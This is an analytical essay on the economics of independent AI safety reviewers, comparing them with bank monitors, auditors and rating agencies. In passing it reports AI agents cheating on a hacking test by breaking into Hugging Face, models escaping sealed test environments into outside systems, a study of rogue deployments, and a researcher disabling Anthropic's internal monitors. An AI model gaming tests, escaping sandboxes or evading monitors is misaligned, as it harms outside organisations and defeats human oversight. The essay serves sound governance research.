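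Concern for reputation might partly replace the threat to close the bank, and Diamond notes that losing reputation resembles a penalty for a borrower. But a reviewer loses its reputation for missing a fault only if an accident reveals the fault or someone finds it by repeating part of the review. Staff who care about the purpose of the work will probably do it well without any threat. Business Standard reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, has described the organisation as accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". He may well mean it, but the public can't close METR down or withdraw a deposit.

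Diamond doesn't think the contract is enough, even for banks. Depositors can't see whether a bank has kept its loans diversified, and banks don't or can't commit to doing so, so supervisors have to make sure they do.

### Few developers, with similar faults

People can judge a banker by results when the banker has made many unrelated loans, and they could judge a safety reviewer with many unrelated cases the same way. Suppose a serious accident follows 2% of a careful reviewer's clean reports (those that find no serious fault) and 10% of a careless reviewer's. After a year in which each reviewed a hundred developers, the careful reviewer would have about two accidents on record and the careless one about ten, so people could probably tell them apart.

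There are fewer than a hundred frontier developers. With four, the careful reviewer would have no accidents in a year 92% of the time, and the careless one 66% of the time. A year without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence of which reviewer the public had hired. Several years would provide more evidence, but the models and the reviewer's methods would have changed by then.

These figures also assume that accidents at different developers are independent. Diamond's two-loan bank depends heavily on the same assumption about its borrowers. If the two businesses are unrelated, one has a 20% chance of doing badly when the other does. If that chance rose to about 46%, the bank would have to charge around 31.25% interest to pay its depositors, and borrowers would be no better off than with no bank. Something similar happened in 2008–09. Diamond recalls that when house prices fell,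 mortgage defaults became much more correlated, the protection from pooling loans almost disappeared, and securities that investors had thought safe turned out to be much riskier.

AI developers use similar methods and compete to release similar products, so their failures are probably related. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's models also escaped test environments that were meant to be sealed and got into outside organisations' systems. Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents since July, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*.

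The timing of the disclosures is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies went looking for incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI promised a much broader review of what its models had done. If nobody had searched, some of these incidents would have come out at other times or never. But the resemblance between the OpenAI and Anthropic cases doesn't depend on when the companies reported them.

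When failures at different companies are related, a reviewer is harder to judge, but its findings are useful to more people. If agents at one company break out of a test environment to cheat, engineers at the other companies know to check for the same behavior. A finding about one developer may then be useful to every developer's customers. It would be much less useful if each company failed in its own way.

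### The same question, and an answer that everyone can use

In Diamond's example, all 10,000 lenders want to know how much money the project brought in, and one answer satisfies them all. Brundage and colleagues hope an AI audit could similarly serve as a common reference point for companies and government agencies that would otherwise each have to evaluate a system themselves. They expect buyers without much technical skill to gain the most. A hospital or a town council, for example, probably can't judge a model for itself, though a large software company may be able to.

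A review can be shared only among parties that need the same question answered. If the thousand parties fell into ten equal groups, and each group needed a separate $2 million review, the reviews would cost $20 million in total for a benefit of $10 million. They would not be worth buying even from a perfectly honest reviewer.

In practice the questions would overlap. To answer any of them, a reviewer must first negotiate access to the company and learn how its systems fit together. If $1.5 million of the $2 million went on that common work, one reviewer could answer all ten questions for $6.5 million, which leaves up to $3.5 million for *D*. So one reviewer can serve people with different concerns, provided that most of the expense is in the common work.

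The lenders also benefit because a sum of money means the same thing to all of them. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, doubts that AI safety has a shared measure like this yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that a reviewer could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If a reviewer's verdict were only "adequate", an insurer and a government would then have to guess what it meant.

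She answers that reviewers should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views. This would help when readers have different questions, because they can use the same evidence for different purposes. It also gives some of the work back to the principals, since someone at each insurer and each ministry has to read and understand the evidence. That work grows with the number of readers, though reading a report takes far less work than producing one.

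A reviewer's answer also has to reach people while it is still true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so readers still needed to know about the models it had in November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed an early-warning threshold.

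Charnock and colleagues want reviewers to work inside companies continuously and report at least every quarter. Four $2 million reviews a year would cost $8 million. If the thousand parties still gained only $10 million a year, the most they could afford for *D* would fall to $2 million. More frequent reviews would presumably catch more faults and so raise the gain, but nobody knows by how much.

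### What METR did once and what it did for each company

METR's Frontier Risk Report comes closest so far to having one reviewer check several developers for everyone else. It covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR assessed whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, which is a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

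Some of the work served all four companies, and some of it METR had to do again for each:

| Part of the work | How often |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question and the framework | Once |
| Designing the tests | Once |
| Testing the most capable internal models | For each company |
| Agreeing terms and getting access | For each company |
| Gathering non-public facts about how the company uses and monitors its agents | For each company |
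| Writing a private report and settling what METR could disclose | For each company |
| Attacking the monitoring systems from inside | At Anthropic only |
| Writing the public report | Once |

To assess what the agents could do, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Such tests take a lot of effort to design, but METR can reuse them on the next company's model. Any number of readers could also use the same public report, which was more than 300 pages long according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

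The monitoring test inside Anthropic is harder to reuse. A METR researcher played a misbehaving AI model and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they do much of their hard thinking in written reasoning that a monitor can read. These findings are useful evidence about Anthropic's monitors and give Google's engineers some ideas to try, but they don't show whether Google's monitors work.

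Investigating an accident is just as specific to one company. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR then had to start another investigation for the Anthropic incidents, even though the two cases were similar.

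A shared reviewer still saves money on the work it does only once. If preparation cost $1 million and reviewing each company cost another $1 million, one reviewer could cover four companies for $5 million, while four separate reviewers would need $8 million. Diamond's inequality doesn't include this saving, because *m* counts the people who want the answer, not the companies under review. A second round should be cheaper still if METR can reuse its agreements, and Charnock and colleagues recommend standard contracts for that reason. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

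METR also disclosed the compromises that came with the companies' cooperation, which gives a rare look at *D* in practice. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn quietly before approving the release of its information, and the public might never have known. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It says it still stands by its conclusions.

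METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. That matters little to a citizen who wants to know whether AI agents in general could get out of control. But a business choosing between the four companies would want to know which is safest, and so would an investor or an insurer.

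## When do many monitors find more than one reviewer?

Diamond's inequality compares costs on the assumption that one monitor learns as much as ten thousand would. That is reasonable for his borrower, but people in different positions come across different faults in AI safety work. A customer whose chatbot gives away somebody's home address has learned something that an engineer reading the developer's logs may never notice. The engineer can also see things that no customer will. So one reviewer could cost far less than many monitors and still miss faults that they would have found.

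### Fifty monitors against one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding a particular fault, and fifty customers and outside researchers each have a 5% chance. If the fifty work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore about 92%, higher than the reviewer's 80%.

The monitors do better than the single reviewer only if enough of them look. If ten of the fifty look and the other forty leave it to somebody else, the chance of finding a problem falls to 40%. It takes 32 monitors to match the reviewer.

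The monitors may also all miss the same faults. Suppose 30% of faults leave no trace outside the company. Outside monitors then can't find more than 70% of all faults, however many of them look, and fifty would find about 65%.

| Who looks | Chance of finding a fault if outsiders could see any fault | Chance if outsiders can't see 30% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 80% | 80% |
| 10 monitors | 40% | 28% |
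| 50 monitors | 92% | 65% |
| Reviewer and 10 monitors | 88% | 86% |
| Reviewer and 50 monitors | 98% | 93% |

With the blind spot, replacing the reviewer with fifty monitors lowers the chance of finding a fault, but adding the monitors to the reviewer raises it from 80% to 93%. The table assumes that the reviewer is equally good at finding both kinds of fault, and that its misses are independent of the monitors' misses. If some faults are hard for anyone to find, the monitors add less.

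The numbers are invented, so we can't learn from them how many people would take part or what they would look for. Economists have tested both in places where a central auditor and the people affected could each check the same work.

### Village roads in Java

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) describes an experiment he ran in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its government normally spent in a year. Local officials could steal some of the money by billing for rocks that nobody delivered or claiming wages for villagers who had worked for free.

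Officials in 283 of the villages, chosen at random, learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely examine the project, rather than facing the usual audit chance of about 4%. The auditors would inspect the accounts and the road, then read out their findings at an open village meeting.

Olken also tried to strengthen monitoring by the villagers. Officials already had to explain their spending at public meetings, but usually only 30 to 50 of roughly 2,500 adults came. Villagers considered it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided who got one. In about a third of the villages, Olken's team arranged for 300 or 500 invitations to be handed out before each meeting. In another third, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form, and a member of the team read out a summary of the answers at the meeting.

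To measure the missing money, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about pay. Olken built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody steals any. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

The audits reduced missing spending on the roads from 27.7% to 19.2%. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points, though one of his estimates is only about five. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit, so the prospect of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors asked for. Expecting a safety review might likewise lead a developer to do better work. The detection table leaves out that benefit because it counts only the faults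 that somebody finds.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which would not prove theft in court. Village heads who faced an election within two years responded most strongly to the audits, probably because they had the most to lose from a bad report.

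Some officials may also have found another way to profit. Relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. The average household had a 30% chance. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Olken thinks hiring relatives may have been a substitute for stealing, although officials who wanted a better road might also have hired people they trusted. An AI developer could respond to review similarly by moving staff from other work to the work its reviewer examines.

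Olken estimates that an audit cost $335, or about $500 including villagers' time and the economic cost of raising taxes to pay for it. He finds a net gain of $245 per village, even after counting the corrupt officials' lost income as a cost.

### Wages, rocks and free-riding

The invitations brought in about 15 more people per meeting, an increase of roughly 40%, and most of the newcomers held no position in the village. Attendees discussed possible corruption more often, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

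That average combines very different results for wages and materials. Where villagers received invitations without comment forms, missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing spending on materials did not fall. Materials made up about 68% of the road budget and unskilled labour only 20%, so the improvement in wages barely changed the total.

Free-riding could explain the difference. A worker who exposes stolen wages may get his own pay back, but if he exposes missing gravel, the whole village shares the benefit of a slightly better road. A lack of information about materials doesn't seem to be the reason, because in a household survey, villagers' suspicions of corruption matched inflated prices for materials and had almost no connection with missing wages. The invitations also reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend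 the meetings. Olken calls this last finding speculative, because the share of outside workers wasn't random.

The comment forms had little effect on average, but the results depended on how they were distributed. When schools sent them home with children, missing spending fell by roughly five to nine percentage points, close to the effect of an audit, although the estimate is less certain. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, nothing improved. More money was missing in those villages, yet the people who filled in the forms rated the project better, probably because the heads had given the forms to their supporters.

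So Olken's experiment doesn't show that local monitoring is useless, and it didn't compare an audit with equal spending on participation. Still, the audits reduced missing spending without villagers having to organise anything.

### Clinics in Uganda

Monitoring by the people affected had more encouraging results in a Ugandan experiment. Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, studied public health clinics whose patients took part in two rounds of village meetings. Local nongovernmental organisations encouraged villagers to take more interest in their clinic and hold its staff to account. A year later, these communities were doing more monitoring, and health workers appeared to be trying harder. The study also found lower mortality among children under five, heavier infants and more vaccinations.

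In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tested a programme modelled closely on the first. Their analysis covers 187 health centres and 7,288 households. Villagers saw a report card that compared their health centre with the district average. They drew up a plan to improve the centre, and staff made a separate plan. The two groups then met to agree what each would do, and organisers returned every six months to check progress.

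After 20 months, villagers in the programme were not monitoring or pressing the staff any more than villagers in places without it. Their use of the centres, their health and their children's survival had not measurably improved on average either. Treatment quality rose by 0.07 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.077, both well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally regard as a small effect. The clearest practical gain was that health centres in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs.

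Since villagers did no more monitoring, Raffler and colleagues think the meetings influenced health workers directly. The improvement in treatment was nearly twice as large where local government officials, who unlike villagers could discipline staff, chose to attend. But the officials' attendance wasn't random, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so this is only weak evidence that supervision from above worked better.

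About 100 people came to the average community meeting, but fewer than 20% of households surveyed in these villages had heard of the meetings. Low awareness alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because the earlier meetings had also reached only a small share of households.

The researchers suspect that the programme came too late to repeat the first result, because health in Uganda had improved a lot in the ten years between the trials. The new programme did reduce child mortality where it was still relatively high, and similar studies in other countries tend to find larger effects where health is worse. But only Björkman and Svensson's study found increased pressure from citizens, so even the more successful later programmes may have worked in some other way.

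Patients also had trouble knowing whom to blame. When a clinic had no medicine, a nurse might have sold it or the government might never have sent it. The report card showed the shortage but not its cause. AI users often know even less. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company that made it may be careless, or it may be careful but not know how to prevent the problem.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

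Patients who can't judge or punish a clinic might still be able to tell someone who can. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In a *police patrol*, Congress looks for problems by examining what agencies do, whether or not anyone has complained. In a *fire alarm* system, Congress gives people affected by an agency ways to complain and waits for complaints. A Federalist Society account of the theory lists whistleblowers, interest groups and constituents among those who complain.

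McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are usually more efficient for Congress because other people do most of the searching, and Congress can save its time for cases that matter to somebody. A Congress that seems to be ignoring an agency may therefore be relying on others to report problems. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe scholars who equate delegating power with giving it up, because officials can use their expertise to mislead the politicians meant to control them. Alarms address this common worry by giving politicians a second source of information.

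Congress also does a great deal of oversight without being prompted by a particular complaint, so alarms have not replaced patrols. Alarms depend on somebody noticing the problem, caring enough to report it and expecting an answer. Workers in Olken's villages had much more reason to raise the alarm about wages than about gravel. A fault that does no harm for years before causing a catastrophe may set off no alarm until it is too late.

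False alarms also cost money. Suppose an AI developer receives 10,000 complaints a month, 50 of which describe real safety faults, and each complaint takes 15 minutes to read. Staff would spend 2,500 hours reading them, or 50 hours for each fault found. That might be a good use of their time, but the developer has to pay for it even if the users who complain are unpaid.

### What users, researchers and employees can report

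AI users are good at noticing faults that affect them. A customer who gets a wrong medical answer or finds private data in a reply has a reason to complain, as the Indonesian worker had when officials stole his wages. Millions of people use these systems in ways that no tester would think of, so their reports may reveal problems that appear only in unusual conversations.

But some faults give users no reason to complain. If a model helps someone plan a biological attack, the only witness outside the company may be the person who wanted the help. The potential victims don't know the conversation took place. A company that received no such complaints would learn almost nothing about whether its safeguards worked.

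Outside researchers can look for such faults deliberately. In *flaw disclosure*, a researcher tells the developer about a fault and usually allows time to fix it before publishing the details. The same trick often works on several companies' models, so one report may help all of them if they all receive it. But testing a safeguard can look just like trying to abuse it, and the company may close the researcher's account. A written promise not to punish honest testing would make it safer for more people to take part.

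A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for each valid fault they report. It is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, but the prize may have to be larger when many people search. Suppose fifty people each spend $1,000 worth of time looking for a fault, each has a 5% chance of finding it, and only one finder gets paid. Someone searching alone would need a prize of at least $20,000 to make the effort worthwhile. With fifty people searching, each wins only about 1.8% of the time, so the prize has to be about $54,000. The company pays it 92% of the time, at an average cost of $50,000, which covers the time of all fifty people, including those who duplicated the work or found nothing.

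That still costs much less than the $2 million review. But bounty hunters usually see only what the company lets them test. They may find a way past the filters on a released model without learning whether anyone at the company reads the filters' warnings. No prize would have helped them find the weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, which METR's researcher could reach only from inside the company.

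Employees don't share this blind spot. A few hundred engineers may know which tests the company skipped or which warnings a manager ignored. But an employee who reports a fault publicly may lose their job and struggle to find another, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. If twenty people know about the same fault, each can hope another will speak first. Whistleblowers can reveal serious problems, but outsiders shouldn't treat employees' silence as evidence that there are none.

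Comment forms like Olken's could let a reviewer hear from employees at less risk to them. Adding the forms to invitations did not make villagers more likely to discuss corruption, but it did make meetings more likely to take serious action. Olken thinks people who heard the summary of the forms learned that others shared their doubts. Engineers who separately distrust a safeguard may also not know that their colleagues do. A reviewer could collect anonymous answers from all of them and report the pattern. It should contact staff directly, since managers who choose the participants could do what the neighbourhood heads apparently did.

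A reviewer can also make outside complaints more useful. It can sample them, trace what the company did about each, and search internal records for the same fault elsewhere. If users report a problem that the company's own tests should have caught, the reviewer knows which tests to examine first. None of this helps with faults that nobody has noticed yet, so the reviewer must still spend much of its time looking where there have been no complaints.

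### Two or more reviewers

A few expert reviewers might offer some of the advantages of many monitors while still seeing inside the company. In banking, for comparison, Diamond's theory favours one bank for each borrower, yet many firms borrow from several. *Multiple-bank lending* (Carletti, Cerasi and Daltung, 2004) cites research in which 89% of small Italian firms did so, with a median of five banks, while small American firms had a median of two.

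Their model explains why this can make sense. Let *m* be the probability that a bank notices a borrower's misbehaviour and corrects it. If *k* banks check independently with the same probability, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*,

which is the formula behind the fifty monitors. Checking with probability *m* costs a bank ½*cm*², where *c* is a constant, so each further increase in thoroughness costs more than the last.

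Start with banks that use only their own money. A bank that lends alone raises *m* until the extra cost, *cm*, equals the extra gain. Suppose this happens at 80%, which makes the extra gain 0.8*c*. Now two banks share the loan equally. Each receives half the gain, and its check matters only if the other bank has missed the problem, so each chooses the *m* at which

½ × 0.8*c* × (1 − *m*) = *cm*.

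With two banks, each catches misbehaviour about 29% of the time. Together they catch it only 49% of the time, compared with 80% for one bank alone. With three banks, the combined figure falls to about 45%.

Deposits can reverse this result. A bank that borrows from savers has less reason to check carefully, because some of the benefit goes to the savers, who are more likely to be repaid. If the bank can lend only a limited amount, sharing lets it take a small part in many projects instead of financing a few alone. Its total returns become more predictable, as in Diamond's larger banks, and it keeps more of the benefit from its checking. Carletti and colleagues find that sharing is best when this improvement outweighs free-riding and duplication, which is more likely when banks are small compared with the projects, firms are less profitable and monitoring is expensive. If the banks have no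 deposits, sharing is always worse than financing projects alone.

AI safety reviewers have no depositors, so the main benefit of sharing in the model doesn't apply to them, even though they are often small compared with the companies they examine and their work is expensive. But they can still free-ride on each other. A reviewer who knows that a second team will examine the same safeguards may skip some of the tedious checks, especially if nobody can tell which team missed a fault.

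Suppose both reviewers still work as hard as one would alone. If each has an independent 80% chance of finding a fault, together they find it 96% of the time. In the running example, a review costs $2 million and brings benefits of $10 million. If those benefits come from finding 80% of the faults, finding another 16% is worth $2 million. A complete second review also costs $2 million, so even under these ideal conditions it only breaks even.

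A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose the developer hides the evidence of 10% of its faults from both, and each still finds 80% of all its faults. Together they find about 89%, so the second review adds only about $1.1 million in benefits. Something similar could happen without concealment if both teams used the same tests or had trained in the same place.

Dividing the work avoids most of the duplication. One reviewer might examine security at all four of the largest developers while another examines tests for dangerous biological knowledge. In OpenAI's pilots, Apollo Research and Transluce similarly look at different questions. But four specialist reviewers visiting four developers would need sixteen sets of access terms instead of four. And if each subject has only one reviewer, nobody is likely to catch what that reviewer misses.

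A second opinion is therefore most useful on a narrow question where a mistake would be especially harmful. If two teams separately tested the safeguards against biological weapons, they would duplicate only that part of the work. Each team would have to choose its own methods, and neither could share its results until both had finished. Otherwise the second team might look only where the first had already looked.

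## Who should choose and pay the reviewer?

In an *auditee-pays* arrangement, the company under review pays the reviewer and usually chooses it too, as companies already do with accountants and credit rating agencies. This avoids the problem that stopped the thousand parties from buying a review, because a developer can't wait for someone else to pay once a review is a condition of doing business. But it gives the reviewer a reason to keep the developer happy. Even two teams that work separately could both go easy on a developer if each hoped to be hired again.

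### What the reviewer gains by hiding a fault

Suppose a reviewer finds a serious fault that the developer would prefer to keep out of the report. If the reviewer reports it, the reviewer loses future business worth *V*. If the reviewer issues a false clean report, that business is safe, but there is a chance *q* that somebody exposes the fault, and the reviewer then loses *L* in other clients, damages or the right to practise. If only money matters, the reviewer will resist giving the false report when

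*q* × *L* ≥ *V*.

*V* is the amount by which the verdict changes the reviewer's expected future income. Suppose the developer's business would bring the reviewer $8 million in profit over the next few years, and the reviewer has a 90% chance of keeping it after a clean report but a 15% chance after a bad one. The difference is 75 percentage points, so *V* is 75% of $8 million, or $6 million. If *q* is 20%, *L* must be at least $30 million.

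That may be optimistic about *q*. In the earlier example, a serious accident followed 10% of a careless reviewer's clean reports within a year. If accidents exposed false reports no more often than that, and nothing else exposed them, *L* would have to be $60 million. A small reviewer may not have that much to lose. If its assets and all its future earnings come to $20 million, no punishment can be large enough unless the chance of exposure is at least 30%.

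Changing who hires the reviewer can do more than threatening it:

| Situation | *V* | *q* | *L* must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $6 million | 20% | $30 million |
| Reviewer also has $24 million of consulting profit at stake | $30 million | 20% | $150 million |
| Second team back-checks some of the work | $6 million | 60% | $10 million |
| Someone else assigns the reviewer | $0.4 million | 20% | $2 million |

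The last row assumes that a bad report lowers the reviewer's chance of future work with this developer by only five percentage points. Assignment by someone other than the developer leaves the reviewer much less to gain from dishonesty, though it doesn't make the reviewer more honest.

A common safeguard is to forbid fees that depend on the verdict. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised OpenAI's terms for outside testers, OpenAI pays them in money or subsidised computing and never ties the payment to the result. This rules out the most direct kind of bribe but does nothing about *V*, because the developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire somebody else next year.

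Tirole (1986) studied this kind of deal in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. An owner employs an agent to do the work and a supervisor to watch him. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of how easy the agent's job is, and can show it to the owner or hide it, but can't forge it. The agent is better off if the owner never sees the proof, so he offers the supervisor a share of his gain to hide it. The owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay to hide it. The owner still does worse than with a supervisor certain to be honest, and that loss is part of *D*, the delegation cost in Diamond's inequality.

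People who depend on AI safety work would struggle to outbid a developer. If a bad report would delay a release and cost the developer $100 million, the developer could offer the reviewer almost that much to stay quiet, while the thousand parties stand to gain only $10 million altogether. They would do better to make it difficult for the developer to reward the reviewer. That reward is a secret payment in Tirole's model, but when the developer pays for the review, it can be next year's contract, which is legal.

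The formula describes a reviewer who knows the truth and considers lying. Real cases are usually less clear, because a reviewer has to decide whether a fault is "serious", whether one more week of testing is worth an argument, and whether a manager's explanation is good enough. Someone who would never lie might still decide each of these questions in a client's favour.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

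The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants that could pollute heavily to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this for some of the plants.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for audits under new rules, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid auditors the same fee for every plant, which was enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent technical staff then revisited a random sample of the plants to repeat the readings, a step called a *back-check*. In the second year, auditors also earned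 more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants greatly underreported violations. They reported that about 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the true figure at about 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

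Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and told the truth more often when the plant wasn't their client, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the change in the reports. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most, which were also the ones the regulator was most likely to punish.

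This is the best evidence there is that a reviewer's incentives affect both the verdict and the behaviour of the company under review. But the experiment changed every part of the truthful-reporting condition. Random assignment and central payment reduced *V*, back-checks increased *q*, and accuracy pay gave auditors more to lose. No group of plants had only one of these changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The higher fee might have mattered too, since an auditor paid too little to take proper measurements may invent them. Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, but comparing the two years wouldn't isolate its effect, because by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real.

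There is reason to think the parts of the Gujarat scheme depend on each other. With random assignment alone, an auditor would have little reason to lie but also little reason to visit the plant, since they would be paid either way. Back-checks alone would catch some false readings, but plants could still hire auditors willing to risk getting caught. A funder who adopted only the cheapest part of the scheme shouldn't expect the same 80% drop in false reports.

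AI safety work would be harder to back-check than chimney emissions. Another technician can put a probe in the same chimney a few days later and compare the two readings. A second team reviewing a developer would often face a changed model, and the two teams might disagree in good faith about what they saw. Paying reviewers for accuracy could work for narrow questions with checkable answers, such as whether the logs cover every server. It would work badly for judgements about whether a model might deceive its developers, because a reviewer could earn the bonus by guessing what the second team would say.

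### Bond ratings paid for by borrowers

Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but around 1970 they began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead. White (2010), in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies*, lists the photocopier among the possible reasons. Once investors could easily copy each other's rating manuals, fewer of them had to buy one. If that is right, free-riding helped push the industry into having the rated companies pay.

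The two largest American rating agencies began charging issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. They rose mainly for bonds where the agency had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

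Standard & Poor's raised its ratings just as it began to bill the companies, and mainly for the ones that paid most. The higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, since the agency might have been too strict before, but the timing and pattern make that explanation seem unlikely.

Competition between raters may make their ratings less reliable. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third credit rating agency, Fitch, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Fitch's growth wasn't random, so something else might have contributed. The result still fits the condition well, because a company with a third agency available can more easily switch, which raises *V*, and an agency that expects to earn less in future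 has less to lose from a damaged reputation, which lowers *L*.

Competition can also make the published verdict misleading even if every reviewer stays honest. Suppose each honest reviewer has a 30% chance of missing the faults in an unsafe developer and giving it a clean report. A developer that hires three reviewers and publishes only the best report, a practice called *ratings shopping*, will have a clean report 66% of the time, or 83% of the time with five reviewers. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop AI companies from looking around for a favourable auditor. A public register that lists every review a developer commissions, before work on it starts, would also help.

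A competitor paid by a different party seems to have the opposite effect. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, looked at companies that Standard & Poor's already rated when Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began rating them too. Afterwards, Standard & Poor's ratings responded more to changes in the companies' credit risk. A reviewer working for a developer might likewise be more careful if a reviewer working for someone else were going to check the same safeguards.

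### Let the developer pay

AI developers have the money now, and reviewing them is arguably part of the cost of building something dangerous. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages $200 million a year from each, and no donor has provided close to that much.

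Anthropic announced that it pays Accenture directly, and in the same announcement it called for pooled or government funding in the long term. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes that contradiction its main point. The criticism is fair, but no such fund exists, and Anthropic would have had to wait a long time for one.

Accenture's other business with AI developers may matter more to it than the fee. Besides the joint business group that it runs with Anthropic, it planned to train 30,000 consultants to help clients adopt Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Accenture's agreement to evaluate Anthropic isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*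 reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. A damning report could therefore upset a business partner and perhaps worry other developers considering hiring Accenture.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum terms. AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears not to meet the condition on other commercial business. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include economic and operational independence, which seems hard to reconcile with a joint business group.

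Accenture's size does count in its favour. It has thousands of clients outside AI who pay for its judgement, so it could lose far more than a small nonprofit if somebody caught it hiding a fault. Whether that is enough depends on *q* and on who inside the firm makes the decision. A partner whose career depends on the Anthropic account may worry more about losing that account than about the firm's reputation.

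In November 2026, OpenAI announced four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is reassuring, but a possible sale at that price would be worth far more to a reviewer's owners than any fee, and a ban on tying a reviewer's pay to its verdict wouldn't cover it.

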